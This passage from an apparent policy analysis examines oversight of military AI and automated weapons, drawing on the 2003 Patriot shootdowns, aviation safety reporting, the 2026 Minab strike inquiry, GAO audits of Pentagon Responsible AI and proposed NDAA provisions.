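or about one in 50. That is surprising enough to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the tool has a 98% chance of having got worse. The sample's error rate is 4.5%, and a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 8% would be reasonably consistent with it.

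The tool's error rate may also have been above 2% from the start. If the 2% figure came from 20 errors in 1,000 test cases, the true rate could have been close to 3%. At that rate, about 15% of samples would contain nine or more errors.

The navy should have chosen its threshold before anyone saw the result. Otherwise Penrose can say that nine is normal variation and that he would have worried at ten. The table shows what each choice would mean if staff check 200 cases every month:

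| Errors that trigger a review | False alarm in one month, if the rate is still 2% | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance in one month of catching a rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.9% | 46% | 79% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 22% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 9% | 55% |

Eight seems the best threshold, since a false alarm means a few days of checking and a missed rise in errors could lead to the loss of a ship. The navy could apply the rule in two steps to avoid restricting a good tool every other year. If a sample contained eight or more errors, staff would check another 200 cases within a week. If the second sample also contained eight or more, Greaves would restrict the tool. An unchanged tool would have about a one in 400 chance of being restricted this way. Twelve errors in a single sample would justify restricting the tool at once.

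Under this rule, staff take a second sample because of the nine errors. They should also check whether most of the errors happened at night or in one kind of weather.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Those were two of its 11 engagements, an 18% rate that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. In a third incident, a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

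On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists the causes that a board of inquiry found. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available worldwide, not just Iraq's. The Tornado's transponder did not reply to the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because it had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery did not have the codes for a second, unencrypted signal. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew knew little about other traffic in the area.

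The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures. That finding is compatible with this account of their training, because the procedures themselves contributed to the shootdown.

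A Patriot shot down the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, gives the most detailed account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

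Other accounts differ from Hawley's. According to the official summary, in a news story kept by the AI Incident Database, the command centre ordered the launch. In Lewis's version, an operator approved the system's recommendation. The remedy depends on which account is right. Better-trained operators might have questioned a recommendation, but if Hawley is right, nobody had decided to fire and the controls needed changing.

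Most of these weaknesses had shown up before the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, noted that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises. Its task force was "puzzled" that there had never been enough support to fix the problem properly. Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble with automatic mode. He mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War and similar incidents in later operational tests.

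Hawley attributes the inaction to the Army's complacency after its success in 1991. The Army treated automatic mode as proven, then cut operators' training and left crews with less experience. The mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the computer had far less clutter to sort out than in busy airspace. Hawley raised his concerns with the people who developed the system and its training, but without success, and he moved on when his project ended. His account deserves some caution because he is judging his own foresight, but the task force found the same pattern with the identification system. In both cases somebody knew about the fault, but apparently nobody had to respond to the warning by a set date.

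A rare fault was also much more dangerous in 2003 than it looked in an exercise. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights among about 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending. At a rate of one wrongful shot per million sightings, two million sightings would be enough to explain both losses.

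The reviews made sensible recommendations. The Defense Science Board wanted a working identification system, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better data links between air defences, and more control for operators. The British board asked for closer coordination between the people who plan airspace and those who use it. The commander who reviewed its report added a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

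The Army added similar incidents to its training and accepted that Patriot could be wrong. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not much longer, that crews still changed jobs before they became expert, and that tests of new software still produced the same kinds of error.

Air defences still shoot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg hit a US F/A-18. According to Janes, the Navy blamed poor joint training and a crew that did not challenge a doubtful decision forcefully enough. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American jets on the second night of the Iran campaign. All six aircrew survived.

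### Confidential reporting in civil aviation

In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks before. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at other airlines.

The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA their accounts of errors and near misses. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, alert the FAA to urgent hazards and put the reports in a public database. NASA can't fine anyone or take away a licence, so people have less reason to fear reporting to it than to the regulator.

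The FAA also promises not to use these reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. It normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has no recent record of violations. This gives pilots a good reason to report their mistakes.

A navy needs to give the same protection to people who report their errors, because the person who made an error may be the only one who knows why it happened. A sailor might admit that he nearly approved a shot at a police launch because the warning hid part of the picture on his screen. If he expects a reprimand, he will keep quiet and the next sailor will use the same screen. The protection shouldn't cover sabotage, deliberate recklessness or lying to the inquiry.

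Removing names from safety reports works less well on a warship, because there may have been only one person on watch at 02:10, and the tool's log records what that person did. The navy should therefore rely more on a written rule that bars commanders from using safety reports for discipline. The reports should go to a safety office outside the ship's chain of command.

### Keeping safety inquiries apart from legal ones

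A legal inquiry is meant to establish whether somebody broke a rule and should be held responsible, while a safety inquiry is meant to find what to change to prevent a recurrence. The Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry (SI)* (2013) also gives prevention as the purpose. American services usually run the two inquiries separately after a serious aircraft accident. Witnesses can speak to the safety board in confidence, and commanders can't use their statements for discipline. The legal board receives the wreckage, recorder data and maintenance records but conducts its own interviews.

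The F/A-18 case shows why this helps. Hawley recounts that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to ready, although Central Command said publicly that no discipline was warranted. An officer facing a reprimand has reason to say little about misunderstanding the controls, but that misunderstanding was probably the most useful thing an investigator could learn.

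The board of inquiry and the police investigation should start at the same time. After one British tank fired on another near Basra in March 2003 and killed two soldiers, the board of inquiry did not convene until the military police had finished their investigation in May 2004, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*. If an AI model changed every month, a 14-month wait would allow 14 new versions, any of which might still contain the fault.

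A safety inquiry can't replace a legal one. An Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port in March 2026, and survivors said commanders had ignored warnings about the port's poor defences. An unnamed official quoted in the Associated Press's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* said the Army's inquiry was meant to establish facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. A wounded major has asked Congress for an outside investigation. The military will struggle to persuade families to accept confidential testimony if nobody else is investigating who was at fault.

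Secrecy and combat make incident inquiries worse. The Army's report on the Iranian drone attack in Kuwait runs to nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them blank, and gives little guidance on preventing another, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). In war, witnesses move to other units, the enemy may hold the site, and a crew under attack won't stop to save files. The Defense Science Board often had too little data to determine exactly why the Patriot failures occurred.

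Systems should save their logs automatically and copy them off the ship or vehicle. The Defense Science Board set a good example for publishing findings. Its full report on Patriot is classified, but the Board released a short summary that describes the main failures clearly enough for other services to learn from them.

### What investigators would need after Minab

The US Defense Department has still not published its findings on the strike that hit the school in Minab in February 2026. An unnamed official said the department opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). By July the administration had not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the investigation had been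 almost complete for months, but the department said it was still going on. Bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release.

The claims about the strike therefore have very different support:

| Claim | Who makes it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Unnamed US officials and several news investigations | The United States has not formally accepted blame |
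| The targeting record was out of date | Officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg and CNN | Accounts agree and satellite images fit them, but the department has published no finding |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg | Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and Semafor's sources blame people |
| An algorithm picked out the school | War on the Rocks (2026), as something others had reported | No public evidence shows it |

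Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the department whether AI had identified the school and whether a person had verified the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said only that people kept the final decision on what to attack. Former officials told O'Connor, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), that AI systems in the campaign had largely worked as programmed. Even if that is true of Maven, the program may still have moved the school up the list or made an old record look current.

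An investigator could answer most of this from a few records:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Edit history of the site's entry in the target database | Who reviewed the entry, when, and why it still listed a military site |
| The analyst's 2019 note and its access log | Whether anyone preparing the strike could have seen it |
| The images used, with their dates | Whether reviewers had any chance of noticing a school |
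| Maven's logs, including the model version, inputs and outputs | Whether software nominated the site, ranked it or only displayed it |
| What the screen showed the reviewers | Whether it gave the age of the information |
| Requests for target vetting or image comparison | Whether anybody asked for a further check |
| Times of each review and approval | How long people had to look |
| Training records and the supplier's contract | Who staff thought was responsible for catching stale data |

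Some of the answers may be embarrassing without revealing anything useful to an enemy. For example, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that nobody has said publicly whether vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, took place. The same article traces the target database to the 1980s and reports that GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. If that is correct, this was another known weakness that nobody fixed before a war.

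The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command has already tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI to recheck intelligence. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026) reports that Palantir has built tools to flag information that might disqualify a target. Both changes seem worthwhile, but an AI checker will also miss the school if it never receives the analyst's note. Until the department publishes the cause, allies and other commands can't judge whether these changes address it.

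### Suspending and retiring a system

After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. He thinks it was lucky that no more missiles came. The order was understandable after two shootdowns in 11 days, but in stopping the part of Patriot that had failed, it also removed protection that had worked well.

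Greaves can avoid that choice if the navy prepares smaller steps. She might warn all ships about a fault, turn off one function, or limit the tool to certain waters before she withdraws it. She should be able to order any of these on suspicion and review the order within, say, three days. Lifting a restriction should require more evidence than imposing it, as well as Farrow's agreement.

Crews also need to be able to work without the tool. The Army found that Patriot officers who had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years had lost some of their skills for tracking aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). If lookouts stop identifying boats for themselves, Greaves will hesitate to suspend even a bad tool. One watch a week with the screen off would keep the lookouts in practice and show how much the tool helps.

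The navy should retire the tool for good if retraining repeatedly fails to fix a dangerous fault, the supplier stops supporting it, or a better replacement has passed its trials. Other systems may still use the tool's labels after it is removed from the ships, so a crew could switch it off and still see its old guesses on the ship's main chart. The navy should trace and remove the tool's connections to those systems, and require fresh approval before anyone brings it back. It should also keep the final version and its logs for several years, since investigators may need to run the model again to examine an old incident.

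## Auditing the arrangements and keeping them staffed

The navy could set up all the safety arrangements the vessel tool needs and lose most of them within a few years. For example, Ms Farrow retires, nobody replaces her, and her trial crews gradually return to other work. The tool would still label most boats correctly and the table of duties would still have her name in it, so people outside the navy would probably notice nothing until an accident. Somebody therefore has to audit the safety arrangements as well as the AI.

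### Telling a working safety body from a paper one

An auditor should look for evidence that a safety body is doing its job, such as minutes that record a disagreement, a trial that had to be repeated, or a fielding date that moved because of a test result. A charter and an organisation chart are weak evidence, because any ministry can produce them.

The auditor should also identify the AI tools in use first, then check whether the safety office oversees each one. The office's own list will show only the tools it already watches. Suppose it lists 40, but the auditor finds 52 by checking invoices and network logs and talking to crews. The 12 missing tools are probably a more serious finding than anything in the files on the other 40.

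Several kinds of outsider can do this work, with different powers:

| Who checks | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | See secret files and visit at short notice | They work for the minister whose arrangements they judge |
| Inspector general (US) | Investigate inside the department and report to Congress as well as the secretary | The president can dismiss the inspector general |
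| National audit office | Follow the same problem for years, across several services | It can recommend changes but not order them |
| Legislative committee | Question ministers in public and propose changes to the law | Members have little time and few technical staff |
| Allies | Refuse to use a system or connect to it | They see only what the service shares |

### What GAO found in October 2026

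The most detailed public audit of military AI oversight is GAO's review of Responsible AI in the US Defense Department, which compared the department's progress with its own 2022 plan. The plan listed 64 actions and assigned each to an office. In April 2026, nearly four years later, the CDAO's records showed that 29 of the actions were still incomplete.

That is 45% of the plan, but the percentage gives every action the same weight. One of the first actions the services and agencies completed was to name or hire a Responsible AI lead. An agency can name a lead in an afternoon, and the action would count as complete whether or not anyone listened to that person afterwards.

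A 2023 memo set out ten posts for the Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, and seven of the ten were still empty in February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The division's council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work from the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to find out what others were doing while it built its own oversight. GAO warned that the council could lapse again without a charter.

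GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025, and each answered for one AI project. They included the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives most of the counts:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had them or had started |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |
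| Requirements that match the department's Responsible AI tenets | Four said their project had none |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three didn't know |

At least two organisations had therefore created or started to create an oversight body without taking steps to define what it would do. The six teams that had identified risks had at least looked for them. The other four each had an unusually safe project, a very new one, or nobody looking for risks, so their answers don't establish that their projects were safer.

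In their replies, some services described obstacles that more headquarters staff wouldn't remove. The Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the riskiest work happens. The Air Force reported that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models, which is mostly a contracting failure.

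The survey can't show how common any of these problems are. It covered ten projects, under 3% of the 378 the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO said the results do not generalise. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share from about 7% to 65%. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have decided who will monitor the result. The officials were also describing their own projects, and the monitoring that seven of them expected was still a plan. The survey closed five months before Hegseth's strategy memorandum, so it gives little evidence of what the push for speed has changed.

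CDAO officials also said that the true number of AI projects was probably higher than 378. If so, auditors cannot yet draw a proper random sample of the department's AI projects, because there is no complete list. Finishing the list would cost little compared with most of the 64 actions and would improve every later audit.

The department agreed by email with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. A GAO representative said that it had done neither by 22 October, which isn't surprising after eight days. But CDAO officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring, so it is unclear what the department agreed to do about staffing.

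The department's record on older GAO recommendations is mixed. After GAO's 2022 review, the CDAO set up a yearly check on whether the AI strategy needs revising, and GAO accepted that this fully met its recommendation. The recommendation to define who does what is still open. So is one from 2023, when GAO found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department seems to find it easier to add a process than to settle who has authority or to hire people. When an organisation agrees with a recommendation, auditors should ask for a named person responsible, a date and a budget line before recording progress.

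GAO's evidence about the organisation is fairly strong because much of it comes from the department's own records and officials. But none of this proves that thin oversight has made a particular weapon less safe.

### Keeping the posts filled

A safety office can be short of people even when nobody wants to weaken it. Suppose it has ten posts, people stay for two years, each vacancy takes six months to fill, and a newcomer needs six months to become useful. Each post then goes through a 30-month cycle with 18 useful months in it, so on average two posts are empty, two people are learning, and six are fully effective. With four-year postings, nearly eight would be effective. If the service kept two-year postings but recruited each successor six months early, no post would be empty and between seven and eight people would be effective. (The figures are invented, but many military postings are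 about this short.)

Reorganisation makes staffing gaps much longer. The department created a joint AI centre in 2018, folded it into the CDAO in 2022, moved the CDAO in 2025 and renamed it in 2026. The 2025 move reversed an earlier decision to have the office report to the top of the department. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* explains that the original reporting line was meant to produce an "empowered" office. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new position lets the office move much more quickly. That may well be true of delivering AI tools, but if a department reorganises every three years and stops hiring for a year each time, it will be unable to fill safety posts for a third of the time.

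A minister can limit the damage by exempting safety posts from hiring freezes during a reorganisation. If that isn't possible, someone should record who is doing the work of each empty post, or which work has stopped. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that the shortage could also make it harder to teach the wider force what AI can and can't do, so the harm from an empty post may occur on a ship rather than at headquarters.

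### What legislatures can require

The Barrier Removal Board can't waive a safety requirement that Congress has put into law. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains several such requirements for AI.

Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA creates a team under the head of the CDAO to assess AI models across the department. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, the team must assess the major systems by 2028 and then brief Congress. It closes by 2030. Lawfare adds that the team's framework must cover testing, security and compliance with ethical principles.

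The act doesn't provide the staff for this work. If 60 systems count as major and each takes two people three weeks, the team needs 360 person-weeks, or about seven people working full-time for a year. The act lets the team draw on other parts of the department, but the office that leads it has not managed to staff its own safety division.

Section 1535 sets up a committee on the long-term future of AI, including its risks. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Responsible AI council had no such legal duty to meet. The committee could still meet four times a year without deciding anything, so Congress should ask what it decided as well as when it met.

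Section 1061 gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the department's legal analysis. The Institute for Law & AI counts the policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the act's most important AI provisions. This matters because the deputy secretary can waive the senior review of such weapons, and outsiders otherwise have almost no way to learn of a waiver.

Congress sometimes writes exceptions into its own rules. Section 1532 bans the department from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and certain others, but the secretary may waive the ban case by case for research and some national security work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A legislature that wants a firm rule on testing should therefore read the waiver clause as closely as the rule.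 It also has to be willing to use its control over funding, since an office that misses a reporting deadline, as the operational test office did after its cuts, usually faces no consequence beyond a letter of complaint.

The bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further, but it isn't law. The Senate committee's version would put the existing review of autonomous weapons into statute, so that nobody in the department could set it aside unless Congress allowed it. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require:

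- a way for operators to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- a central store of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records of targeting logic are close to what an investigator would need after a strike like the one on Minab. The nuclear ban does not cover the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. The text also relies on the operational test office to make sure that systems work against a real opponent, but the department asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

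A House Armed Services Committee draft included its own programme for reporting AI incidents, alongside a framework for deploying new models rapidly. Incident reporting therefore has some support in both chambers and is probably the easiest of these measures to agree on. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both bills as attempts to limit the department's power over policy.

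The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate version failed a procedural vote on 14 July and has not come back. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and that both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. The AI provisions could well return, because they largely follow a bill co-written by Senator Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee. The likely new House chairman has promised more public testimony and a revived investigations subcommittee.

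Britain relies more on inquiries. Its directive on AI is ministry policy, not statute, so a minister could rewrite it without a vote. A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 studying AI in weapons and urged the government, among other things, to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, which the government declined to do. The Commons Defence Committee reported in January 2025 on the ministry's AI skills and capacity. Ministers have to answer such reports publicly, normally within two months, but they don't have to change anything.

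An inquiry also ends, and its members move on to another subject. A committee could get more from the same effort by reviewing the RAISOs' annual assurance statements every year. These already exist, so it could request them with secret details removed, pick two systems and call the officials who signed to give evidence. In a similar exercise in Britain, an outside panel returned after two years to check what the ministry had done about the Nimrod review.

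### NATO's review board and pressure from allies

NATO defence ministers set up a Data and AI Review Board in October 2022, with experts nominated by member countries. Its main task was to write a certification standard that would turn NATO's six principles for responsible use of AI into checks that a company or ministry could apply to a project. The principles cover lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, human control and bias. The board started on the standard in February 2023 and planned to finish that year. NATO does not seem to have published a completed standard or a list of systems that have passed one.

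The obvious system for the board to start with is the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025. Updates would still be a problem, because a committee of national experts can't recertify a model every month. The board could instead certify how a supplier tests and reports changes, but it would then need to visit the supplier to check that it follows those procedures, as the US Navy does with its shipyards.

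NATO can't inspect a member's forces without permission, and countries choose whether to adopt its standards. Allies have more influence when they are deciding whether to connect to another member's system. Suppose the navy wants to share its vessel labels with two allied navies during a patrol. Each ally can refuse to show the labels on its own screens until it has seen the error rate at night, which gives the navy a reason to run the night trials it has been postponing. Other countries could also copy, without waiting for NATO, Britain's rule that a RAISO must be satisfied with foreign AI before anyone uses it.

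This works best between partners who need each other about equally. A small navy that depends on American intelligence will hesitate to turn down an American targeting tool, because a refusal would hurt it more than it would hurt the United States. Allies acting together might get test results that none could get alone. I do not expect them to hold the United States to a rule that its own leadership wants to drop.

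### Six numbers to track

A minister needs a few figures that fit on one page, and an auditor needs to know how each could mislead:

| Measure | How someone could game it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety posts filled | Abolish empty posts, or give the titles to people with other full-time jobs | Hours of safety work, against the original number of posts |
| Waivers granted | Cancel the rule, or declare the project exempt | Exemptions and cancelled rules, counted with the waivers |
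| Systems in use with tests incomplete | Shorten the test plan, or call the system a pilot | The first version of the plan, and the number of users |
| Time to close a hazard | Close the easy ones, or mark a hazard closed after a change of wording | The age of open hazards, and a retest of some closed ones |
| Safety stops upheld | Discourage officials from refusing anything important | How many refusals there were and how serious |
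| AI tools missing from the official list | Steer the auditor towards a tidy unit | Whether the auditor chose the units herself |

Some of these tricks don't require dishonesty. The Responsible AI Division could go from 30% staffed to 75% by cutting six of its seven vacant posts, and an official might do that simply to tidy the records.

The average time to close a hazard is the easiest figure to get wrong by accident, because it can leave out hazards that are still open. Suppose the navy finds 20 hazards in a year, closes 15 in ten days each, and still has five open after 200 days. The average for closed hazards is ten days. Including the open ones at their present age raises the average to 57.5 days, and it will keep rising until they are closed. Those five are probably the hardest and most dangerous, so the minister should see them listed by name.

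Stops are harder to interpret. If Farrow refuses ten versions in a year and the admiral upholds nine of the refusals, the rate is 90%. If she refuses two the next year and he upholds both, the rate is 100%, but she may only have learned to avoid refusals he would overturn. Suppliers may also have improved. To find out, the auditor would have to talk to her and look at a few of the versions she approved.

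The auditor should calculate the figures herself from original records. Nobody's promotion should depend on the figures, because people are much less likely to manipulate them when a bad result can't harm their careers. She should also keep visiting when the figures are good, since the US Navy's submarine safety programme grew lax during its best years.

Most of this can be public. A navy can report that it granted seven waivers and has two safety posts empty without telling an enemy much, as long as it leaves out which tests it skipped. Legislators can then ask why the number of waivers rose from three the year before.
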